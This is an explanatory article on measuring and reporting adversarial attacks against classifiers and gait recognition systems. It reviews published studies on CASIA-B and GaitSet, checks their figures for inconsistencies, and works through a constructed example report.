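*AttackBench* ran nearly all the attacks with their default settings, so a low score may be due to poor defaults. The comparison is fair for someone who will use an attack as supplied, but it doesn't show how well the attack could perform after careful tuning.

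### A weak attack or a robust classifier

If an attack needs many perturbations, the classifier may be hard to fool, or the attack may be bad at finding small changes. A narrow confidence interval doesn't show which is true, because a weak attack can consistently give a misleadingly high count.

Suppose an attack needs a median of 10 pixels on an ordinary classifier and 80 on a hardened one. The experimenter then tries a second attack, with two possible outcomes:

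| | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 10 | 80 |
| Second attack, outcome 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Second attack, outcome 2 | 8 | 70 |

In outcome 1, the hardened classifier is barely more robust than the ordinary one, and the defence mainly interfered with the first attack. Testing the first attack on the ordinary classifier would not have revealed this, because that attack works well there. Outcome 2 supports the claim of robustness but doesn't prove it, since a third attack might need only 12 pixels.

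This can happen with real networks. PGD₀ scored 42.6% on one network and 91% on another, and its changes were much further from the best known ones on the first. Someone who tested both networks with PGD₀ alone would overestimate the robustness of the first by more.

In *AttackBench*, one version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the size of the L2 perturbation. Several other attacks reached 100% on the same networks, so the failures on the remaining 61.7% are due to the attack and don't measure the classifiers' robustness.

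If a black-box attack finds smaller changes than a white-box attack, the white-box attack must be using its extra information badly, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Often this happens because the defence has made the gradient useless, as in the earlier example of rounding pixel values.

For the same reason, agreement between several attacks is more convincing when they work differently. Ten attacks that all follow the gradient can fail together. The same problem limits *AttackBench*, which includes only gradient-based attacks. On a classifier with misleading gradients, an attack could score 100% while all the attacks miss much smaller changes that would fool the classifier. The published version of *AttackBench* advises testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

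If strong attacks of different kinds, including one designed against the specific defence, all need large changes, and more steps and restarts barely lower the counts, that is good evidence of robustness. Only a certificate can rule out a smaller successful change. A single smaller change that fools the classifier is enough to show that the first attack was weak.

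## What published attacks on gait recognition report

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. Researchers have attacked it much less often than ordinary image classification. *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021), a survey, discusses two attack studies, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) still calls for more research on such attacks. Later studies report more fooling rates, but they rarely use the same success rule, unit or attack budget, and some of the published numbers contradict each other.

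### From video to identity

Most camera-based systems first separate the walker from the background in every video frame. This gives a sequence of silhouettes in which the person is white and everything else is black.

Some systems then average the silhouettes over a walking cycle into a single greyscale picture, the gait energy image. Each pixel's value is the fraction of frames in which the walker covers it, so a pixel covered in 12 of 30 frames gets 0.4. The torso appears bright because it hardly moves, while the swinging arms and legs leave grey areas.

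Sequence models work on the silhouettes themselves. GaitSet, for example, is a neural network that takes any number of silhouettes in any order and computes a list of numbers, called features, for the whole recording. To identify a new recording (the probe), the system compares its features with those of labelled recordings (the gallery) and returns the person with the closest match. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes matched to the right person. Unlike an ordinary classifier with one label per person, such a system can identify people who were not in its training data, as long as they are in the gallery.

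Most of the camera studies use CASIA-B, a dataset from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has 124 people, each filmed from 11 angles on ten walks: six normal, two with a bag and two in a coat. Researchers often train on the first 74 people and test on the other 50, using four normal walks per test person as the gallery and the other six walks as probes.

When a system uses a gallery, an attack's success depends on the gallery as well as the probe. On CASIA-B, researchers usually compare each probe separately with gallery recordings from each of the ten other angles and average the results. An altered recording can fool the system against one angle but not another, so the fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the attack succeeds, with ten comparisons per recording.

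### A universal perturbation on gait energy images

Bukhari, Yasmin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Gait Recognition-Based Smart Surveillance Systems Against Universal Adversarial Attacks*, added the same perturbation to every gait energy image. They attacked a classifier with one label for each of the 124 people in CASIA-B, trained on four normal walks per person and tested on the other two. The test set had 248 images, two per person, which implies a single camera angle, since all 11 angles would have given 2,728 images.

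The researchers built the perturbations from the training images and compared them with random noise. They then retrained the network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images and built new perturbations against the retrained network.

| Limit on the perturbation | Fooling rate, training images | Fooling rate, test images | Random noise, test images | Test images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
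| L2 of 8 | 39% | 47% | 8% | 2% |
| L2 of 10 | 68% | 72% | 8% | 2% |
| L∞ of 0.06 | 21% | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| L∞ of 0.08 | 70% | 74% | 8% | 2% |

The fooling rate here is the share of all images that the network gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. The average accuracy on unaltered images was 97.61%, so about 6 of the 248 images would count as fooled even without an attack.

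This barely affects the high rates. At a rate of 47%, the attack fooled the network on 45.7% to 48.2% of the images the network had classified correctly, depending on how many of the network's errors the attack happened to correct. At 72%, the range is 71.3% to 73.8%.

Including clean error in the fooling rate affects low rates much more than high ones. Of the 8% for random noise, about 2.4 points are clean error, so the noise added only about 5.6 points. After retraining, the network's clean accuracy was about 97.98%, so its clean error was about 2%, the same as its fooling rate. The perturbations therefore added no measurable error, which is a better result for the defence than a "fooling rate of 2%" suggests.

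Bukhari and colleagues were right to compute new perturbations after retraining, because the old ones were made for a different network. But they tested the retrained network only against the type of attack it had been trained on, so we don't know how well it would resist perturbations computed separately for each image.

The fooling rate also rises steeply with the size limit. Increasing the L∞ limit by a third, from 0.06 to 0.08, raised the rate from 30% to 74%.

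The fooling rate was lower under the L∞ limit of 0.06 (30%) than under the L2 limit of 10 (72%), even though the L∞ limit allows perturbations with a larger L2 norm. The images have 240 × 240 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.06 gives an L2 norm of 0.06 × 240 = 14.4 (assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the limits suggest). The L2 limit probably gave the higher rate because it lets the attack make large changes to the few pixels that matter most.

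If all 248 images were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the 72% would be 66% to 77%. If the two images of each person always had the same result, there would be only 124 independent results, and the interval would be 64% to 79%. Both intervals are for one perturbation and don't account for how much the rate would vary if the researchers built another.

The clean accuracies are also slightly inconsistent. The five runs gave 97.98%, 97.58%, 97.92%, 97.17% and 97.38%. With 248 images, 242 correct answers give 97.58% and 243 give 97.98%, so 97.92% is impossible, and so is 97.38%. Either the number of test images varied between runs or the paper contains misprints. This barely affects the fooling rates.

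### Altering one frame in forty

He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition*, attacked GaitSet by replacing some of the silhouettes in a recording with artificial ones. A generative network produced the replacements, so they still look like a person walking. The attack was white-box and replaced 1 in 40, 1 in 20 or 1 in 10 frames, which is two, four or eight silhouettes in a recording of 80 frames.

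The CASIA-B accuracies appear only in a graph, but there are exact figures for CASIA-A, a smaller dataset of 20 people filmed from three angles. GaitSet had been trained on CASIA-B, and its clean accuracy on CASIA-A was only 67.78%. Each person had three probe recordings per angle, which makes 180 probes in total, and each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of probes. The last three columns below follow from these counts.

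| Frames altered | Correct out of 180 | Accuracy | Wrong after the attack | Fall in accuracy | Right becomes wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 122 | 67.8% | 32.2% | | |
| 1 in 40 | 51 | 28.3% | 71.7% | 39.4 points | 58.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 28 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 52.2 points | 77.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 6.1% | 93.9% | 61.7 points | 91.0% |

The paper gives the last accuracy as 5.11%, but its figures for the three angles (6.67%, 8.33% and 3.33%) average 6.11%.

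The definition of fooling rate matters far more here than it did for Bukhari and colleagues because the clean error is so large. With one frame in forty altered, the fooling rate is 39%, 58% or 72%, depending on the definition. The 58% figure best describes the attack, although it is only a lower bound.

On CASIA-B, He and colleagues ran two controls that replaced the same share of frames as the attack. One used real silhouettes of other people, and the other used artificial silhouettes that the attack had not optimised. Both lowered GaitSet's accuracy only slightly, so most of the attack's damage comes from the optimisation rather than from the presence of a few foreign frames.

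In the targeted version, GaitSet had to identify the walker as a specific other person. The table shows how often it did.

| Frames altered | CASIA-B, normal walk | CASIA-B, bag | CASIA-B, coat | CASIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 15.1% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 37.6% | 43.2% | 45.5% | 36.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 65.6% | 68.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% |

The CASIA-B figures are averages over 11 camera angles, and the success rate varies widely between them. When one frame in forty was altered and the subject walked normally, the rate was 34.6% at 0°, where the walker is in line with the camera, and 7.7% at 72°. An attacker who can choose the camera would do much better than the 15.1% average.

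The normal-walk figure for each angle also comes from only 50 people. The 1,000 comparisons behind it match 100 recordings of these people against ten gallery angles each.

He and colleagues also tested the altered recordings on GaitGAN, which uses gait energy images. Altering one frame in 40 reduced its accuracy from 52.2% to 49.1%, and they concluded that gait energy images are more robust than GaitSet's features. Averaging the frames does weaken this kind of attack, because turning a pixel from black to white in one of 40 frames raises its average value by only 0.025.

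However, the attackers also had full knowledge of GaitSet and none of GaitGAN, so GaitGAN would probably have done better even if both had used silhouettes. Bukhari and colleagues had full knowledge of a network that used gait energy images, and fooled it on up to 74% of the test images. Gait energy images may well protect against a few altered frames, but they don't protect against an attack designed for them.

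### Inserting frames until the attack succeeds

He and colleagues also measured a mean required count, in a separate experiment that inserted artificial frames into a recording instead of replacing existing ones. They took 30 consecutive frames from each recording, so every clip had the same length, and ran an untargeted attack on GaitSet. First they fixed the number of inserted frames at one to five:

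| Inserted frames | Fooling rate | Gain from the last frame added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.49% | 52.49 points |
| 2 | 85.27% | 32.78 points |
| 3 | 96.29% | 11.02 points |
| 4 | 98.43% | 2.14 points |
| 5 | 99.44% | 1.01 points |

Then they added frames to each clip until the attack succeeded. It succeeded on every clip, with a mean of 1.6 inserted frames. (The headings in the paper's table are the wrong way round. "Dynamic evaluation" stands above the fixed numbers and "static evaluation" above the mean, while the text uses the two terms the other way round, as Dong and colleagues do.)

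Since there were no failures, the mean over successes and the capped mean are the same. The median is one frame because a single frame was enough for just over half of the clips.

The mean can be checked against the fixed-budget results. The mean required count equals the sum of the shares not yet fooled after zero frames, one frame, two frames and so on. Here this is

1 + 0.4751 + 0.1473 + 0.0371 + 0.0157 + 0.0056 = 1.68,

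or slightly more if some clips needed more than six frames. This rounds to 1.7 and not 1.6. There are several harmless explanations:

- He and colleagues may have cut off the second decimal instead of rounding.
- The adaptive attack gets a new chance each time it adds a frame. A clip that was fooled by one frame in the first run counts as a success at one frame, even if a separate run with two frames would have failed.
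- Clips that GaitSet misidentified before the attack may have entered the average as zero. A clean error of just over 3% would be enough to bring the mean below 1.65.

The third possibility matters most because the table doesn't give GaitSet's clean accuracy on the 30-frame clips. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 52.49% were fooled by one frame and how many GaitSet already got wrong.

The number of perturbations also depends on whether it counts inserted frames or optimisation steps. One inserted frame is a small change to a recording, about 3% of the resulting 31 frames, but producing it takes many optimisation steps. The paper's main experiments used 100 steps per attack. If each added frame required another run of 100 steps, the mean of 1.6 frames would correspond to about 160 steps per clip.

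The count is also specific to GaitSet. He and colleagues attacked SelfGait, a model that takes frame order into account, by inserting four frames into 30-frame clips. With the frames at random positions in clips of normal walking, SelfGait's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 19.1%. It was therefore wrong on 81% of these clips, compared with 98% for GaitSet with the same number of inserted frames. The position of the frames made little difference. Accuracy stayed between 17.7% and 20.0% across nine fixed arrangements, from all four at the start to an even spread.

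### Patches placed by reinforcement learning

*Evaluating gait system vulnerabilities through PPO and GAN-generated adversarial attacks* (Saoudi, Jaafari and Jai Andaloussi, 2026) describes an attack that covers part of a gait energy image with a small patch. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, moved the patch to find a position where the classifier would fail. The researchers tested the attack on CASIA-B and on OU-ISIR Treadmill B, which has 68 people on a treadmill in up to 32 combinations of clothing.

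The results depend on a number of "patch transition steps". The table shows them for all the people in each dataset. The paper does not give the sums.

| Dataset | Steps | Attack success rate | Adversarial accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 1 | 29.84% | 68.75% | 98.59% |
| CASIA-B | 3 | 44.19% | 53.03% | 97.22% |
| CASIA-B | 5 | 65.87% | 31.40% | 97.27% |
| CASIA-B | 10 | 42.16% | 60.86% | 103.02% |
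| OU-ISIR | 1 | 20.66% | 78.21% | 98.87% |
| OU-ISIR | 3 | 33.50% | 68.60% | 102.10% |
| OU-ISIR | 5 | 63.99% | 40.39% | 104.38% |
| OU-ISIR | 10 | 36.60% | 65.10% | 101.70% |

If every image counts once and the attack succeeds whenever the classifier is wrong, the attack's success rate and the classifier's accuracy under attack must add up to 100%. The paper has 20 such pairs, including those for smaller groups of people, and their sums range from 97.2% to 104.4%.

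A different definition of success can't explain this. Under label change, an image that was wrong before the attack and keeps the same wrong label counts in neither column, while one that the attack corrects counts in both. Only these two kinds of image can move the sum away from 100%, so the difference can't exceed the clean error. The same limit applies to the other untargeted definitions. The highest clean error in the paper is 3.9%, so the sum of 104.38% is impossible. If the average clean errors are used as the limit (1.9% on CASIA-B and 2.3% on OU-ISIR), 11 of the 20 sums are impossible.

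The two columns must therefore describe different sets of trials, or weight them differently. The printed formulas also suggest this, because adversarial accuracy is divided by the number of predictions and the success rate by the "Total Number of Perturbations Attempted". If the program tries four positions on an image and only the fourth works, the success rate is 100% per image but 25% per attempt. This is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the sums would be far below 100% if Saoudi and colleagues had counted every position. Both columns are labelled as averages, and they may be averages over different runs.

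Another difficulty is that the attack results don't separate people in the training set from people in the test set. For the clean accuracy, Saoudi and colleagues describe the usual split of CASIA-B, with 74 people for training and 50 for testing. Their attack results cover groups of 25, 74 and 124 people, so the largest group must include people from the training set. A network may be harder to fool on its training data, as the results of Bukhari and colleagues suggest (39% on training images and 47% on test images at the smaller L2 limit). Separate rates would have shown whether that happened here.

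### Why the success rate falls at ten steps

On CASIA-B, the success rate rises to 65.87% at five steps and falls to 42.16% at ten. It falls by 24 to 29 percentage points in all five groups of people that Saoudi and colleagues tested, across both datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the step count were only a maximum, an attack that keeps its successes could not have a lower success rate at ten steps than at five.

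Saoudi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The patches may be overfitted, so closely tailored to the model that they no longer work across different gait samples. Or there may be a threshold of complexity beyond which further changes no longer help.

Given the method described, overfitting doesn't explain why the success rate falls. The program looks for a position on each image separately and tests it on the same network that decides whether the attack succeeded, so a patch only has to fool that network on that image. A threshold could explain why the success rate stops rising, but not why it falls. The search ends as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so a search of up to ten moves includes every chance to succeed that a search of up to five has.

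The numbers would make more sense if "steps" meant how far the patch moves at a time. The paper's section on running time mentions episodes of 50 steps, so the 1, 3, 5 and 10 in the table are probably not the length of the search. With moves of one pixel, 50 moves take the patch at most 50 pixels from its starting point, in an image 240 pixels wide. With moves of ten pixels, it can reach any part of the image but can only land on about one position in a hundred. A value in between could then work best. If this reading is right, the number of steps is a search setting rather than a budget, and there is no reason to expect the success rate to rise with it. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't define the term.

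The search stops at the first success, so the study could easily have reported how many positions it had to try per image, but it gives no mean or median. It also defines a measure of the patch's visibility, the average L2 norm of the change, but leaves it out of the results table. According to the paper, the search optimised the patch's size as well as its position. The significance of a 65.87% success rate depends on whether the patch covers 1% of the walker or half.

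### One pixel of an averaged image

According to Saoudi and colleagues, Maqsood and colleagues (2023) attacked gait energy images by manipulating single pixels and found significant effects. One pixel out of 57,600 is a tiny change for an attacker who can edit the finished image.

Changing one pixel of a gait energy image can require many changes from an attacker who can only edit the video. The image is an average of the silhouettes in a walking cycle, so turning one of its pixels from black to white means turning that pixel white in every frame. In a cycle of 30 frames, that takes 30 altered silhouette pixels, while changing the pixel's value by 0.1 takes three. A count of altered pixels in a gait energy image should therefore state the size of each change and where in the system the attacker makes it.

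### Attempts against a phone

Some phones and wearable devices can recognise their owner's walk from motion sensors. The device only has to decide whether the walker is its owner, so an attack succeeds when the device accepts someone else. *One Cycle Attack* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020) tested six such systems by submitting single walking cycles from other people, choosing each to differ as much as possible from the failed attempts. The attacker saw only whether the system accepted each attempt.

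The measure is the share of users whose system accepts at least one of the first *k* attempts. This is a fooling rate with a budget of *k* attempts, calculated over users instead of images. When volunteers watched the victim and imitated the walk, the attack succeeded against 20% to 80% of users within five attempts, depending on the system. Within ten attempts, it succeeded against 35% to 100% of users with imitation and 15% to 60% without it.

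These systems make mistakes even without an attack. One of the six, based on an LSTM network, had an equal error rate of 8.09% on the largest dataset, so at its chosen threshold it accepted about 8% of other people's walking cycles and rejected about 8% of the owner's. If a stranger's attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed against 1 − 0.9191⁵ = 34% of users, and at least one of 50 would succeed against over 98%.

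Zhu and colleagues also submitted randomly chosen walking cycles as a baseline, and their attack did better. The attack without imitation succeeded against 58% of the LSTM system's users after 50 attempts, far fewer than 98%. Attempts against the same user are clearly not independent, because some users' systems accept many strangers while others reject nearly all.

The procedure counts the attempts up to the first success, but the paper reports only the shares of users, not the mean number of attempts. For the LSTM system, the median must be at most 50, because only 42% of users had systems that accepted none of the 50 attempts. A mean would depend mostly on the number assumed for those users. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which an attacker needed fewer than two attempts on average, but that work concerned biometric systems in general.

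For a phone that locks after five failures, the success rate at 50 attempts would make it look much less secure than it is.

### Impersonating a particular person

*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of technique to protect privacy. The program alters the silhouettes in a recording so that a gait recognition system identifies the walker as a different, chosen person. A hospital, for example, could then share recordings without revealing who the patients are.

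The main measure is the impersonation success rate, the share of altered recordings whose closest match in the gallery is the chosen person. The test used 120 pairs of source and target recordings from CASIA-B. The pairs included only 15 source people and two targets, so the results are weak evidence of how much success varies between targets. The program used two recognition models, and Duan and colleagues tested the altered recordings on a third that it had no access to.

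The abstract reports an impersonation success rate of 56.7% and a fall in rank-1 accuracy from 89.6% to 15.0%, both for DeepGaitV2, the tested model on which impersonation worked best. Impersonation success rates for the other two models were 53.3% and 32.5%, and the mean across all three was 47.5%.

The study also shows that changing the success rule can reverse a ranking. The table gives means over the three models. The last column is 100% minus the other two columns.

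| Method | Matched to the target | Matched to the true person | Matched to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitProtector | 47.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| GaitProtector without a target | 0% | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| Editing the outline of the silhouette | 30.3% | 5.0% | 64.7% |

GaitProtector is clearly the best of the three methods by the targeted measure but the worst by the untargeted measure, because the system still recognises the true person in 20% of the recordings. Either of the other methods would be better for someone who only wants to avoid identification and doesn't need good-quality recordings. Quality does matter for medical use, and GaitProtector's recordings were better on most of the paper's measures of visual quality.

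Subtracting the reported accuracies doesn't give the exact fall in rank-1 accuracy on the 120 recordings, because the figures from before the change must come from a different set of recordings or a different way of counting. The accuracies after the change all correspond to whole numbers of recordings out of 120 (15.0% is 18 of 120), but the earlier accuracies don't for any of the three models. For example, the paper reports 89.6% for one model, while 107 of 120 would be 89.2% and 108 would be 90.0%.

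The program always ran for 50 optimisation steps, which took about three minutes per recording. The study doesn't report how many steps were needed to fool the third model. Checking that model after each step would give this number, but an attacker without access to the model couldn't use the check to decide when to stop.

### A comparison that mixes different measurements

Saoudi and colleagues present a table comparing their attack with seven others by adversarial accuracy, where a lower number means a stronger attack. Their attack has the lowest, 31.40%. The table can't support this ranking because the entries come from different systems, datasets and budgets, and at least one was not measured under attack.

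That entry is the attack by He and colleagues, listed at 67.78%, which is GaitSet's clean accuracy on CASIA-A. Under attack, GaitSet's accuracy fell to 28.3%, 15.6% and 6.1%, all below 31.40%. With these figures, the attack would rank first in the table at every budget He and colleagues tested.

The 57% listed for Zhu and colleagues is also doubtful. In their results without imitation, one of the six systems had accepted a false walking cycle for 57% of its users after 50 attempts. If the entry comes from this result, it is an attack success rate and should not be listed as an adversarial accuracy. The same mistake may affect the entry for a 2019 attack that replaces the background of every frame, which is listed with an adversarial accuracy of 80%, while He and colleagues give its average success rate as 82%.

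Even a corrected table wouldn't show which attack is the strongest. He and colleagues altered frames in recordings of 20 people and attacked GaitSet on a dataset where it was wrong a third of the time before the attack. Saoudi and colleagues put a patch of unknown size on gait energy images and attacked a network that was 98% accurate on unaltered images. Comparing the two attacks would require running both against the same system, on the same recordings, with a limit on alterations that makes sense for both, such as a maximum number of pixels changed in the original silhouettes.

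## Writing the report for a gait attack

Most problems in the published gait results come from a missing definition or number that the researchers could have recorded during the experiment. The constructed example in this section shows what to record and how to report it.

### The protocol

An imaginary experimenter attacks a gait recogniser using 100 probe recordings of 50 people, one of each person in ordinary clothes and one in a coat. Every recording has 40 silhouettes and comes from the same camera angle. The gallery holds one other recording of each person in ordinary clothes, and the recogniser always names the person whose gallery recording is closest to the probe.

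Before starting, the experimenter writes down these rules:

- The attack succeeds if the recogniser named the right person before it and names a wrong one after it.
- One perturbation is one silhouette replaced with an artificial one.
- The attack replaces one silhouette, optimises it for 100 steps and checks the recogniser's answer. If the answer is still right, the attack replaces one more and runs another 100 steps, up to a cap of 10 silhouettes.
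- The attacker has full knowledge of the recogniser and writes the silhouettes directly into its input.
- A recording that the recogniser still identifies correctly at the cap stays in the results as "more than 10".

### From the counts to the averages

The recogniser identifies 96 of the 100 recordings correctly before the attack. The other four are clean errors, and they stay wrong under attack.

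| Frames altered | Newly fooled | Fooled so far | Fooling rate among the 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 29.2% |
| 2 | 18 | 46 | 47.9% |
| 3 | 14 | 60 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 67 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 72 | 75.0% |
| 6 | 3 | 75 | 78.1% |
| 7 | 2 | 77 | 80.2% |
| 8 | 1 | 78 | 81.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 79 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 83.3% |
| more than 10 | 16 never fooled | | |

The summary figures follow from these counts:

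- Fooling rate at the cap: 80 / 96 = 83.3%.
- Wrong after the attack, over all recordings: (80 + 4) / 100 = 84%.
- Mean over successes: the 80 successes needed 28 × 1 + 18 × 2 + 14 × 3 + 7 × 4 + 5 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 218 frames, and 218 / 80 = 2.73.
- Capped mean: the 16 failures add 10 frames each, so the mean is (218 + 160) / 96 = 3.94.
- Median: with 96 recordings in order, the middle two are the 48th and 49th. The first 46 needed one or two frames and the next 14 needed three, so the median is 3.

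The attack runs 100 steps for every frame it alters, including frames in failed attacks. It therefore averages 394 steps per recording across the 96 recordings.

### Two sentences for the abstract

A careless abstract would say: "Our attack fools gait recognition 84% of the time by altering only 2.7 frames on average."

Both numbers are correct, but they describe different sets of recordings. The 84% covers all 100, including the four that the recogniser got wrong without any attack, while the 2.7 covers only the 80 successes. Altering three frames fools the recogniser 62.5% of the time, but readers will probably conclude that altering about three frames fools it 84% of the time. The sentence also leaves out the cap and refers to gait recognition in general, although the experiment tested one recogniser at one camera angle.

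The data support this version: "Before the attack, the recogniser identified 96 of the 100 recordings correctly. The attack fooled it on 80 of those 96 (83.3%) by altering at most 10 of 40 silhouettes, and on 60 (62.5%) by altering at most 3." If there is room for an average, the experimenter can add that the median was 3 silhouettes, or that the mean was 3.94 with each failure counted as 10.

### Frames or pixels

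The main count should be in frames, as in the example, because the attacker replaces whole silhouettes. Counting pixels in the gait energy image would make the same attack look very different. If three new silhouettes each differ from the originals in 500 pixels, all at different positions, they change 1,500 pixels of the averaged image, but each by only 0.025.

A table of frame-altering attacks should also give the share of frames altered. He et al. compare their targeted attack with the 2019 attack that replaces the background of every frame. The 2019 attack succeeded in 82.0% of cases and theirs in 78.0%, but theirs altered only one frame in five.

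A comparison that matches the number of frames can still be unfair if the attacks run for different numbers of steps. He and colleagues also tested three ordinary pixel attacks on the same share of frames, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. Their own attack lowered GaitSet's accuracy more, but it ran for 100 steps, while two of the pixel attacks ran for 20 and the third for one. Some of its advantage could come from the extra steps.

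### Recordings of unequal length

Every recording in the example has 40 frames, so a cap of 10 frames is also a cap of 25%. In real data, recording lengths can vary widely, so a fixed number of frames can be a very different percentage of each recording. *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark* (2022) presents Gait3D, a dataset in which most recordings have more than 50 frames and the longest has 500. Ten frames are 20% of a 50-frame recording but only 2% of the longest one.

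Whether the number or the share matters more depends partly on how the recogniser combines frames. A gait energy image averages them. GaitSet, as Fan, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenGait*, describe it, takes the maximum of each feature over all frames. Suppose a feature has a value of 0.2 in every genuine frame and 0.9 in one altered frame:

| Frames in the recording | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
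| 40 | 0.2175 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.2014 | 0.9 |

The longer recording dilutes the adversarial frames' effect on the average but leaves the maximum unchanged. The number of adversarial frames is therefore the more natural measure for a recogniser that takes the maximum, like GaitSet, while their share of the recording is more natural for one that averages. Length may still matter for GaitSet, because a long recording is more likely to contain a genuine frame with a high value.

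Some experiments avoid the problem by giving every input the same length. Duan and colleagues used the central 30 frames of each recording and repeated frames when there were fewer. If a recording has 20 frames, ten of them appear twice, so altering one original frame can change two input frames. In a 500-frame recording, changing the 470 frames outside the central 30 has no effect, and an attacker who knows this can leave them alone.

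It is best to count altered frames in the original recording and to explain how the system selects or repeats frames. If the report gives each recording's length beside the number of frames the attack had to alter, readers can calculate what share of the frames that was.

### Camera angle, clothing and bags

The 83.3% in the example hides a large difference between the two kinds of clothing:

| | Ordinary clothes | Coat |
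|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 50 | 50 |
| Correct before the attack | 49 | 47 |
| Fooled within 10 frames | 37 | 43 |
| Fooling rate | 75.5% | 91.5% |

Each group needs its own clean error, because recognisers do worse on people in coats even without an attack. This can change which group appears to be most vulnerable. Sayera, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *RobustGait*, test gait recognisers on videos with blur, rain and other faults, and use two measures that also work for attacks. With a clean accuracy of *C*% and an accuracy of *A*% on the altered recordings,

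absolute robustness = 1 − (*C* − *A*) / 100,

relative robustness = 1 − (*C* − *A*) / *C* = *A* / *C*.

Subtracting the relative robustness from one gives the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. This ratio is the same lower bound as in earlier sections for the fooling rate.

The table below applies both measures to SelfGait, using He and colleagues' results for four artificial frames inserted at random positions in 30-frame clips. The last three rows are calculated from the first two.

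| | Normal walk | Bag | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.1% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 19.1% | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| Absolute robustness | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Relative robustness | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Fooling rate, at least | 79.0% | 84.7% | 85.8% |

SelfGait looks most robust on people in coats when the drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points, but least robust when the drop is measured as a fraction of the starting accuracy. The drop in points is smaller mainly because accuracy on people in coats started lower, so the relative drop is better for judging the attack.

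A report that averages results across camera angles should state whether it includes comparisons between probe and gallery recordings from the same angle, which are usually easier to match. He et al. exclude these comparisons for CASIA-B but include them for CASIA-A.

The contents of the gallery matter just as much. In *MMGait*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GaitSet on people who had changed clothes, using two galleries. One held only normal walks from a single angle. The other added all the recordings of everyone except the person being identified, from every angle and in every walking condition. With the same probes and no attack, GaitSet's accuracy was 55.7% with the smaller gallery and 29.9% with the larger one. A fooling rate measured with one gallery is therefore weak evidence of the rate with the other.

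Splitting results by angle and clothing doesn't increase the number of people tested. CASIA-B's 11 angles and three walking conditions give 33 combinations, but all of them use the same 50 test subjects, and Fan and colleagues warn that so few subjects leave results vulnerable to noise. *Human Identification at a Distance* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a larger test set of 859 people, with one probe and one gallery recording each.

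### Identification and verification

The recogniser in the example performs identification, which means it searches the gallery and names someone. In verification, a person claims to be a particular user, and the system compares the new recording only with that user's. It accepts the claim if the similarity reaches a threshold.

A verification system can make two kinds of error. False rejection means turning away the real user, and false acceptance means letting in someone else. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

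Attackers may want to cause false rejections or false acceptances. Suppose a system falsely rejects 50 of 1,000 recordings of real users (5%) and falsely accepts 10 of 1,000 recordings of other people (1%). One attack makes it reject 380 of the 950 recordings of real users that it had accepted, a fooling rate of 40%. Another makes it accept 297 of the 990 recordings of other people that it had rejected, a fooling rate of 30%.

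All four percentages depend on the threshold. A defender could reduce the 30% by raising the threshold, but this would lock out more real users. The experimenter should therefore fix the threshold on separate, unaltered recordings and report both clean error rates with every attack result.

The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) has separate measures for verification and identification. It explicitly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. Its measures are suitable for reporting errors on clean inputs, but the experimenter has to define what counts as a successful attack.

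Identification systems can also have a threshold, and they name nobody if no similarity reaches it. Suppose an altered recording has a similarity of 0.55 to the wrong person and 0.50 to the right one. Without a threshold, the system names the wrong person. With a threshold of 0.70, it names nobody. That result is a success for an attacker avoiding a watchlist but a failure for one trying to enter a building as another person.

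Rank-1 accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. *RealGait* (2022) reports how often a system correctly identifies people at a fixed false acceptance rate, and notes that this rate equals rank-1 accuracy when the false acceptance rate is 100%. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) makes the same point about face recognition: a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates will return some for a person who isn't in the gallery. Duan and colleagues' impersonation rates also count the closest match, however distant it is, so a system with a threshold might reject some of those recordings.

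Grother and colleagues explain that in criminal investigations, a person reviews a list of candidates, which may be 50 names long. For this use, the report should give the equivalent of FR@50, the share of recordings in which the right person drops off the list.

### Whether the changes survive the silhouette step

The attacker in the example can write silhouettes directly into the recogniser's input. Someone who can alter only the video needs changes that remain after a program separates the walker from the background. He et al. note that this step makes ordinary small pixel changes to the video ineffective, so they trained another network to turn an artificial silhouette into a realistic video frame with the original background.

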